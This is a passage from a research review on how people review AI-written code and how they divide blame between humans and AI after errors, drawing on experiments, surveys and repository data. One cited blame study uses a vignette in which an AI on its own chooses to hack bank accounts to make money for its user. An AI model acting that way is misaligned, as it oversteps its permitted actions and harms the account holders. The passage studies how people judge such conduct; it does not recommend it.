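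Visibility also affects the comparison between AI use and seniority. The author's title appeared with a name and photograph in a header that stayed on the screen, and after each review the engineers were asked for the author's level before they rated the code. Nothing similar drew their attention to AI use. The experiment shows that a junior title can lower ratings of identical code, but not that seniority would still matter more than AI use if both labels were equally prominent.

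Both experiments measured opinions. Three of the four snippets at Microsoft contained planted bugs, eight in all, but Butler and colleagues counted comments without scoring whether they identified a bug, so a remark about a badly named variable counted as much as finding a bug. Some engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

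### Looking longer at the same code

In an early eye-tracking study, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) labelled some fixes as written by humans and others as written by machines, although all of them came from automated repair tools. When reviewers thought that a machine had written a fix, their gaze shifted from the code toward its tests.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, ran a newer version of this experiment with 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, adapted from open-source code written before October 2021, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. Some files had a highlighted header labelling the passage below it as generated by CodeForgeAI, a fictional chatbot. Other participants saw the same passage without the header.

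The researchers measured *fixations*, moments when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and *saccades*, the quick jumps between them. A longer total fixation time means the reviewer spent more time processing the code. Short saccades suggest close, line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming.

Participants spent longer on code labeled as AI-written. The average time rose from 15 seconds to about 20 on one six-line passage, and by about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. The label made little difference on passages that people could read quickly. Many participants said they reviewed the AI's code more thoroughly, but the label didn't change the length of the jumps, so by this measure they read no more closely.

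Looking at code for longer might still help reviewers find bugs. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who fixated longer on buggy code found more bugs. But difficulty also lengthens fixations, so we can't infer from this correlation whether extra time caused by a label would be useful. The researchers planted faults in all four files to make the review realistic, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and did not score which faults each person found.

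Besides identifying who wrote the code, the header gave the prompt that had supposedly produced it, such as a request for a formula to convert Celsius to Kelvin. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some of them looked back and forth between it and the code to check that the two matched. The unlabelled passages had no prompt and no highlighting. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time checking the code against a specification, which would be useful whoever had written it. Showing the same prompt above code labelled as human-written would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the prompt.

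In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said that the label made no difference to how they judged the code. The other 12 said that it changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its code to have sound logic but untidy style, so they concentrated on readability and conventions, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. If reviewers really do this, a label could make some of them miss more bugs and others miss fewer, so that it appears to have no effect on average.

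### Accepting a wrong fix

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a code change and decide whether to accept a proposed revision to it. On GitHub, such a revision can appear inside the review as a ready-made edit that a participant in the discussion can accept with a single action. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision had a human or an AI label. They knew whether each revision was correct, so their measure of acceptance bears on missed errors.

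Singh and colleagues recorded both over-compliance (accepting a wrong revision) and under-compliance (rejecting a correct one), so they could distinguish a better reviewer from one who simply rejects more revisions. When the label names an AI, a reviewer who distrusts AI should accept fewer wrong revisions but reject more correct ones, and a reviewer who trusts AI too much should do the reverse.

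Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no statistical support for a larger effect in complex code than in simple code. Singh and colleagues treat the differences they saw between the labels as exploratory.

"No supported effect" could still mean a real effect that the sample was too small to detect. Suppose half of the participants saw a wrong revision, split evenly between the labels, so that about 96 people saw it under each label. If around half of them accepted it, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. An AI label that raised wrong acceptances from 50% to 58% would probably go undetected, though an increase of that size would matter a great deal to a company that merges thousands of changes a month.

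Still, the complexity of the change had a detectable effect in the same sample. In the hiring experiment by Cecil and colleagues, wrong advice similarly reduced accuracy, while its supposed source made little difference. This evidence suggests that a team that wants to merge fewer bad revisions would do better to break up complex changes than to rely on an AI label to make reviewers careful.

### What reviewers say about AI-authored changes

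*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries who had experience with code review and with AI-authored pull requests. They answered matching questions about pull requests that seemed to come mainly from a person and those that seemed to come mainly from an AI. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-authored ones less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them.

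| Respondents who said that they would | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Block approval if some doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were also less willing to treat test coverage (the share of the code that automated tests run) as sufficient for an AI's change. An AI can write the tests along with the code, so both may contain the same misunderstanding, in which case the tests will pass. Working through the difficult cases by hand avoids that problem but takes much longer.

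The rise in blocking is striking, though 43.9% is still a minority. The question format may have exaggerated the differences. People who answer the same question twice, once about humans and once about AI, can see what the researchers are comparing, and some may feel they should give different answers.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, used a survey of the same size to examine when AI-authored pull requests deserve a reviewer's time. Respondents did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a pull request. They said they would review a change if it was limited in scope, if the submitter explained why the project needed it, and if someone had tested it beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a person to answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. If these were missing, the reviewer had to supply them, a burden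 the paper calls "reviewability debt".

Much of the suspicion of AI-written code concerns the work of reviewing it. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analyses developers' online discussions, includes a report from a team of six reviewers who received 30 pull requests a day. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". That complaint is about the submitter, who should have read the code before asking someone else to, and it would be just as fair if the code had no bugs.

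#### Guessing who wrote it

Outside experiments, a reviewer often has to guess whether an AI wrote the code. Developers in the online discussions believed they could tell. One said that after five minutes with a colleague's pull request of one or two thousand lines, it was clear that an AI had written nearly all of it. Participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues often could not tell, although they had far less code to judge from.

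A reviewer who guesses whether a person or an AI wrote the code gets a distorted sample of AI code. Bloated or oddly commented AI code is easy to recognise, and the reviewer remembers it as the AI's, while careful AI code is mistaken for a colleague's. The reviewer may also mistake a colleague's clumsy code for an AI's, and rarely learns otherwise. Over time, these wrong guesses alone could lead the reviewer to believe that AI code is worse than it is. Nobody has tested this directly in code review, but it requires only that people recognise bad AI code more easily than good AI code.

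Some projects require contributors to disclose their use of AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, and 51% of those policies required disclosure. That is about 60 of the 1,000 projects, so reviewers on popular projects usually can't rely on such a rule. Gai argues against mandatory disclosure because people who fear a penalty may hide their AI use or avoid the tool. If so, mandatory labels would be least accurate for the people with the most to lose from them.

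### How agent-written changes get reviewed

Since 2025, AI coding agents have been opening pull requests, often under their own account names. GitHub's public records of these pull requests show how people review them outside experiments. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged several times faster than people's and attracted less discussion, even relative to the number of lines changed.

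In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had received no human review, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers demand extra evidence from AI. By early 2026, this share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as for pull requests by people. Developers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then grown more careful. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study that followed individual reviewers and found that each approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if the new reviewers who joined were more careful than those who had grown used to agents.

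The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it. She has reviewed the agent's work if the agent counts as the author, but approved her own if she does. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work received more independent review than people's if that developer counted as an independent reviewer, and less if she didn't. Both classifications are defensible, so repository figures on "human review" are hard to interpret unless they define the term.

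In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when they reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a person's. This need not conflict with the finding that agents' pull requests attract less discussion, because the dataset includes only changes that someone commented on. Reviewers may leave most of what agents submit without comment and discuss the rest at length.

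The comparison uses a small part of the data. Only 6,519 conversations, or 2.3%, began with a person commenting on an agent's code. In more than half of the dataset, an AI reviewed code submitted by a person.

Another problem is that Zhong and colleagues classify code by the account that opened the pull request, so code that a developer generates with an AI and submits under her own name counts as human-written. Some of the "human" code must therefore have come from an AI, which could hide part of any real difference between human and AI code. Better technical records of who wrote each line would help, but they wouldn't show how carefully anyone read it.

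Repository data have an advantage over surveys because they record what people did at work rather than how they described it. But nobody assigned agents and people the same tasks. Quick approval may be sensible if developers give agents small, routine changes, and extra rounds of comments may only mean that an agent's code needed more correction. None of these figures measures how many bugs reviewers missed.

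### Why the suspicion is hard to find in experiments

Reviewers say they trust AI-authored code less, yet an AI label had no detectable effect on ratings at Microsoft, or on which revisions people accepted in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. The most obvious explanation is differences in AI adoption. This explains the difference between the Chinese company and Microsoft well, but it explains the survey poorly, because the respondents were already familiar with AI-authored pull requests and still distrusted them. Regular use may remove the stigma from a colleague who had help from an AI without removing doubts about an agent that submits code on its own. Butler and colleagues tested only reactions to AI-assisted colleagues, because their label always named a person as the author.

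The label's visibility may explain some of the remaining difference in results. The highlighted header in the eye-tracking study changed how long people looked, while the single sentence in the Microsoft study had no detectable effect. The two studies measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. A simple experiment could test this by showing people the same label in both forms and asking them afterwards to recall it.

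Code complexity could also keep reviewers' suspicion from having any effect. In the eye-tracking study, the label "AI" added the most reading time when passages were complex. Singh and colleagues found that complexity made people accept more wrong revisions. A suspicious reviewer might therefore spend longer on a complex function, fail to find a definite error, and approve it anyway.

People also describe their own reviewing inaccurately, as Huang's students did when they reported more bias against machines than they had shown. In the eye-tracking study, a test manager with six years of experience said they trusted AI-generated code more than human code and gave it little attention unless they had time to spare, but their eye movements showed that they spent more time on the passages labeled as AI-generated. Self-reports can therefore understate the scrutiny that AI code receives as well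 as overstate it, so researchers can't correct a survey by assuming that everyone exaggerates.

But respondents could give these answers honestly and then ignore a label in an experiment, because a reviewer can reasonably expect more trouble from AI pull requests in general and still judge a particular piece of code on its merits. The survey asked about AI-authored pull requests in general, and respondents presumably thought of those they had received, including large ones that nobody had read before submitting. Experiments show reviewers a short, self-contained piece of code that is identical under both labels, and at Microsoft a named colleague was also responsible for it. Respondents said they would give an AI's work a proper review under conditions close to these.

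This seems the best explanation of the gap, and it implies that the survey and the experiments contradict each other less than they appear to. We still don't know whether an AI label changes how many bugs reviewers miss, since the only experiment here that found a benefit, by Tang and colleagues, had 14 people in each group. Much of the data needed to find out may already exist. Butler and colleagues have 1,341 reviews of code with bugs that they planted or took from earlier studies, along with every comment the engineers left. Someone could use those comments to count how many bugs the engineers caught under each label.

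## Who is blamed when a person and an AI err together

When an error gets past every reviewer, people often assign blame before anyone knows who introduced it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people hold a person more responsible for a team's error when the teammate is an AI than when it is another person, an effect they call AIHR. One might expect people to blame the AI instead, since many distrust AI and most would rather not blame themselves.

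### A loan team with no known culprit

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 participants, who read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team paired a person with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made an error, but didn't establish which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility by moving a slider between the two members. Some imagined they were on the team, while others judged an employee or someone named Jo.

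The table shows the average share, out of 100, that participants assigned to that person.

| Error, and who was judged | With a human colleague | With an AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, oneself | 40.81 | 47.81 | 7.00 |
| Falsified client finances, an employee | 51.42 | 64.59 | 13.17 |
| Wrong file numbers, an employee | 53.83 | 64.96 | 11.13 |
| Loans that clients couldn't afford, oneself | 48.49 | 58.85 | 10.36 |
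| Discriminatory lending (repeated), Jo | 55.08 | 64.10 | 9.02 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeated), oneself | 45.30 | 55.64 | 10.34 |

For the falsified finances, the paper elsewhere gives 65.59 instead of 64.59, which would make the rise 14.17.

The person's share of the blame can rise and still be less than half. In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 47.81 out of 100 and put the rest on the AI. Those who imagined working with a human colleague gave themselves even less. Because the two shares always add up to 100, the slider can't show whether participants blamed the person more or the AI less. A participant who thinks software can't be responsible for anything has to move the slider toward the person, even if she thinks the person did little wrong.

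Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. Most stayed near an even split when they judged two human employees over the falsified finances (standard deviation 10.79), but their answers varied about twice as much when one of the two was an AI (standard deviation 22.68). If those scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a quarter of participants put more than half of the responsibility on the AI.

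Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by *perceived autonomy*, the degree to which someone seems free to choose what to do. People see an AI as confined to its instructions and safeguards, on this account, so they look to the teammate who could have questioned or overridden it. In the study with the falsified finances and the wrong file numbers, participants also used sliders to compare the autonomy of the two members. The person scored 17.62 points higher beside an AI than beside a colleague, and each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.30 more points of responsibility. The path through autonomy is therefore worth about

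17.62 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 points

out of a total effect of 12.15, or 44%.

But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, the same order that weakened the mediation analysis in the Greek grading experiment. Blaming the employee may have led them to describe her as the one in charge. Two rival explanations had less support. Working with an AI didn't make people feel their own worth was threatened, and although participants thought the AI had much less of a mind than a human colleague, this didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

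The researchers did not preregister the studies, and participants only imagined a bank, so nobody approved a real loan or risked a job by accepting responsibility for one. Six comparisons in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, but they all come from one kind of task.

### When the AI chooses the method

If perceived autonomy matters, people should blame an AI more when it seems freer to choose. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. They varied how much the user had asked for. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

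| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money, the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The AI carried out the same theft each time, but participants blamed it about 26 points more when it chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's freedom directly, so their result is better evidence that autonomy affects blame than the mediation analysis of the loan studies.

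Participants also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution, which is close to the but-for test. When the user had ordered the hacking, they considered the user and the AI about equally necessary. They still blamed the user almost 40 points more than the AI, so something other than necessity explains the difference.

Swapping the roles showed that participants also blamed a human more than an AI in the same role, by 20 to 24 points. A person who chose to hack the accounts after an AI asked them for money received a blame score of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. A person who only asked for money scored 50, compared with 26 for an AI. The original and swapped versions were run at different times with different participants, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

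#### Seeing a mind in the AI

Joo found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people also blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, participants assigned the AI 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

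Two experiments then varied how human the AI seemed. In the first, with 163 participants, some read about an AI that allocated vaccines and was described as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and owned a dog. They blamed it 0.66 points more, on a seven-point scale, than participants who read about a plain program. In the second, with 101 participants, the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Tony also received more blame, but that description suggests autonomy as well as a mind. The first experiment is cleaner evidence because the personal details it used have nothing to do with the freedom to choose.

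Joo's result may be compatible with the loan studies, where perceived mind explained nothing, because Joo compared AIs with each other, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. A friendly biography may increase the blame an AI receives without closing the much larger gap in blame between an AI and a person. Even with a name and hobbies, Joo's AIs received less blame than the people and organisations around them.

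It is much less clear whether a humanlike AI can serve as a scapegoat. The company's share of blame fell only when participants had to divide 100% among everyone, so any extra blame for the AI meant less for someone else. When they rated each party separately, nobody else's blame fell significantly. The experiment with Tony also relied on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither the increase in the AI's blame nor the decrease in the company's would have reached the usual threshold for significance.

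Expecting machines to be faultless can have a similar effect. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) gave 48 participants stories about an analyst who worked with an AI. Participants who believed more strongly that automation should be perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI more. After an error, those who rated themselves as expert in AI also blamed it more. This fits the idea that an error counts more against something people expected to be perfect, but the sample is small, and the researchers measured these beliefs instead of varying them.

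### The moral crumple zone

These experiments concern what people think of an imagined AI, but Elish (2019) based the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* on real accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem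 and begun replacing the tubes, but not yet on this plane. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' loss of control.

The pilots did make a fatal error, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she objects that their error came to represent the whole accident. She partly attributes this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, by that definition only the pilot can have failed.

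She describes a similar case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with the filters. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

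Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea of a moral crumple zone, so they can't show how often one occurs. She also describes an exception. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who could not have known that anything was wrong. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had spent months on the cause and had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, and where the operator could see a problem but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

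### Testing it with drivers and automated cars

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had participants read about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a person or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, so only the backup erred. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both erred. Participants rated how far each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. For the machine, the researchers averaged the ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

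When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, with no significant difference between a person and a machine. When both erred, they rated the person 17 points higher than the machine in the first experiment and 13 points higher in the second.

This gap arose because machines scored lower when they shared control with a person. A machine that was the main driver scored 68.02 when its backup was another machine and 57.22 when its backup was a person, although it made exactly the same mistake in both cases. In the second experiment, a fully automated car scored 75.56, while machines that shared control with a person scored 59.50 as the main driver and 48.51 as the backup. Participants considered people and machines equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

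This supports Elish's claim that a human operator can shield the technology from blame. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the nearest person is blamed whatever happened, since participants did not put the blame on the human driver when the machine alone had erred. But participants knew exactly who had done what, unlike someone reading about a crash in a newspaper two days later. Awad and colleagues mention the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators later found no evidence for this.

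The experiments also left out the feature that matters most to Elish, the driver's lack of control. The stories did not vary how much time or information the human driver had, so a participant could reasonably think that he should have braked. A better test of the moral crumple zone would keep the crash the same and make it gradually harder for the driver to prevent. If blame stayed high as control disappeared, participants would be misjudging the driver in the way Elish describes.

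The effect has limits. In a third experiment, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, people and machines received similar blame. In the version of this research published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, almost 5,000 respondents again blamed human drivers more than cars when both had made mistakes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

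People do not show this leniency toward a machine that drives alone. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes caused by either a human or a machine driver, and they blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports the same result in five of six crash scenarios. In the sixth, where a human driver could more easily have foreseen the incident, people blamed the human more. Together with Awad's results, this suggests that people can judge a machine harshly when it acts alone but leniently when a person is also at fault.

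The person's role may also matter. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) asked 628 participants to judge people and machines that acted independently in driving, medicine and military operations. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and this effect was no larger for people than for machines. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. In Awad's car experiments, by contrast, one driver was supposed to watch over the other. Perhaps people are no longer treated the same as machines when they supervise a machine or a machine supervises them, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

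### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

Supervision of this kind is already common in hospitals, where a radiologist can overrule an AI's reading of a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read that an AI had found the bleed or had missed it too. Some also learned the AI's error rates.

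The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. When no AI was involved, just over 56% sided with the patient. That share fell only slightly, to 50%, when the AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly 75% when the radiologist contradicted an AI that had found it.

Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and assume it gets everything right. Jurors are partly justified, though, in judging a radiologist more harshly for dismissing an AI's warning, because the radiologist ignored evidence that one working alone wouldn't have had. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. If nine in ten of its warnings are wrong, dismissing one is an ordinary part of the job, and a juror who doesn't know this can't judge the decision fairly.

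Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist even when the AI had also missed the bleed. The proportion of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned the *false omission rate*, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. This is a little strange, since an AI that sometimes misses bleeds gives a radiologist a reason to check its normal results more carefully. Jurors may have taken the figure as a sign that such bleeds are hard to find.

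A follow-up study, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, shows that the radiologist's workflow also affects blame. In the study, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly overruled the AI's warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the warning, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without the AI. The extra reading changed nothing for the patient, but it is a sensible precaution against anchoring on the AI's answer, so the jurors had a good reason to count it as care.

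#### What the AI's agreement is worth

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested judgements of this kind in two countries. Their participants judged a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after receiving either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. An AI had recommended one of these doses, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 people in the United States were:

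| Dose the patient received | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Each row holds the treatment constant. The AI's agreement added 0.42 points for either dose, more than the 0.29 points added by giving the standard dose. This explains the paper's finding that when the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, people judged the doctor about equally whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. A doctor who accepted it had the AI's support but departed from standard care, while a doctor who rejected it followed standard care without the AI's support.

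The effect was less consistent in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Among 248 German physicians, the AI's agreement clearly helped a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose, while among 1,358 German laypeople it clearly helped only one who gave the standard dose. Despite their medical training, the physicians also rated a doctor who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care as less reasonable than one who accepted it (5.31, compared with 6.03).

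These verdicts can affect how people work. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, told Penn State that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with an AI give radiologists an incentive never to disagree, which leads to unnecessary follow-up tests for patients. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overruled the AI. Fear of blame may therefore make radiologists less willing to correct an AI's errors, even when a hospital keeps them in charge for that purpose.

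### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement depends on whether participants knew who had erred. Participants in the loan studies didn't know, and responsibility moved toward the person. Those in the studies by Meier's team and in Awad's one-error crashes knew who was at fault and blamed them accordingly. An investigator who misidentifies the step that caused a failure can therefore lead people to blame the wrong party, even if they judge fairly from what they have read. But knowing the facts isn't always enough, because Awad's participants blamed the machine less than the person when they knew that both drivers had erred.

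How autonomous an AI seems also affects which people are blamed. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible when the AI worked under supervision than when it worked by itself, and held the other people and organisations connected with the AI more responsible when it was autonomous. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick likewise found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that people blamed the user of an autonomous car less than the driver of an ordinary one, and that blame shifted to others as the person became less involved.

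An AI doesn't need much autonomy to attract some blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to rate the responsibility of a driver and an AI assistant that only gave warnings, on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the assistant's rating was 47 points higher if it had been active than if it had been inactive, and the driver's rating was 28 points lower. Participants still rated the driver as far more responsible than the assistant, which they described as a mere tool.

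In a separate sample of 194, participants assigned no responsibility to a warning device without AI, but they still rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the device was active. That drop was not statistically significant in the paper's main model, although the reported confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. An ordinary device may therefore also slightly reduce the blame a driver receives, even if nobody blames the device.

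Whoever acts last does not necessarily receive more blame. In Awad's first experiment, a driver's blame for a crash in which both drivers erred did not depend significantly on whether that driver was the main driver or the backup, who had the final chance to prevent it. In the second, the machine received about 11 points less blame as the backup than as the main driver. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI always acted last, but the user received more blame after ordering the hacking. The mock jurors always judged a radiologist who had the final say, so having it can't explain why their verdicts differed. They seem to have cared about what the radiologist knew and how carefully he or she had looked before deciding.

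People also assign blame differently when they judge themselves. In the last loan study, participants assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less than they assigned Jo, but working with an AI raised both scores by about the same amount. Joo cites experiments by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people assigned themselves more responsibility than the AI for good outcomes and less for bad ones. This pattern changed with the measure of blame, as Joo's results did. Someone who imagines an error at a bank has less reason to be defensive than someone whose promotion depends on the outcome, so the loan studies probably understate how readily people blame an AI for their own mistakes.

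There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* analysed Twitter posts about AI incidents and found that people often held the AI accountable for bad outcomes, while they judged humans by their intentions. But people are most likely to blame an AI for incidents they already discuss as AI incidents, so the posts can't show whom they blame when a company describes the same kind of event as an employee's mistake.

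### Bias, or a view about who can answer for an error

Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split of blame as the correct response to the loan scenario, because nothing in it showed which member of the team was at fault. An even split makes sense for two employees with the same job. When one member is an AI, participants could reasonably assume that the person had a duty to check the AI's work and that the AI had no matching duty. They may also have believed that only a person can answer for a decision by explaining it, apologising for it or accepting a penalty.

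Elish calls it reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold a machine accountable in ways that serve justice. A machine can't bear legal responsibility either. Someone who assigns 65% of the responsibility to the employee may be applying this principle rather than misjudging who made the error.

The principle can justify giving a machine little blame, but not the belief that it contributed less to the harm. Awad and colleagues asked about both, and found no significant difference between ratings of blame and causal responsibility. So participants seem to have thought that the machine *caused* less of the death when a person had also erred, although the machine did the same thing either way. This looks like a bias, but some participants may have taken "causal responsibility" as another question about blame because it includes the word "responsibility".

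The principle covers more than the operator. The developer who built the system, the manager who bought it and the company that set the workload can all answer for an error. The loan studies offered none of them as an option, so a participant who wanted to blame the bank had to choose between the employee and the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had released the AI without testing it for security risks, participants rated the developer as a major cause. Their ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI barely changed. Elish points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's, which is relevant to Amazon's statements about user error.

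A fair judgement of the operator must also consider what that person could have done. Suppose a loan officer has an hour for each application, sees all the evidence and can overrule the AI without asking anyone. It is reasonable to expect her to answer for the decisions she approves. If the bank then cuts her time to thirty seconds and hides the evidence, much of the responsibility should move to the managers who set those terms, even though her name is still on every approval.

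## Finding which step caused a failure

To prevent a failure from recurring, a team has to find the step that caused it, regardless of who is held responsible. When the work involves one AI, one clerk and one figure, checking the ledger may be enough. Finding the step is much harder when several AI systems advise on a long series of decisions and the result is known only at the end.

### A naval game with two AI advisers

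Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, recreated that situation with a naval strategy game. Each player had five aircraft to protect one carrier and attack another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and another how many to send to attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them, who played six games each.

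The defence was usually a bigger problem than the timing of the attack. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but players scored higher when they sent them later and a few at a time. Yet after a bad game, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack. Among players who kept the same defence, those who had attacked early made about 5.5 times as many timing changes after a bad game as those who had attacked late.

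That ratio comes from the paper's regression, which compares numbers of changes. Parakh and Feigh describe no adjustment for the number of players in each group. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, so the early group may have been larger, and a larger group would produce more changes even if each player were no more likely to make one.

Players who delay their attack after losing may also just be growing cautious. Players shifted toward more defensive strategies after heavy losses than after big wins (*p* = 0.043), though a comparison that included milder results found no clear difference. Some players did revise their defence. Those who had defended as the adviser recommended made nearly four times as many changes of strategy after a bad game as the most cautious players, although many of them settled on another middling strategy.

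The paper does not report how often, overall, players revised decisions that had not caused their loss. To calculate this, the researchers would have had to replay each losing game with a different defence. Instead, they identified the best strategy from players' actual scores. They also asked players whether each adviser had given a completely wrong suggestion, but left those answers out of the analysis. The experiment therefore shows that people often change a less important decision after a failure, but it gives only indirect evidence that they blamed the wrong AI.

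### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

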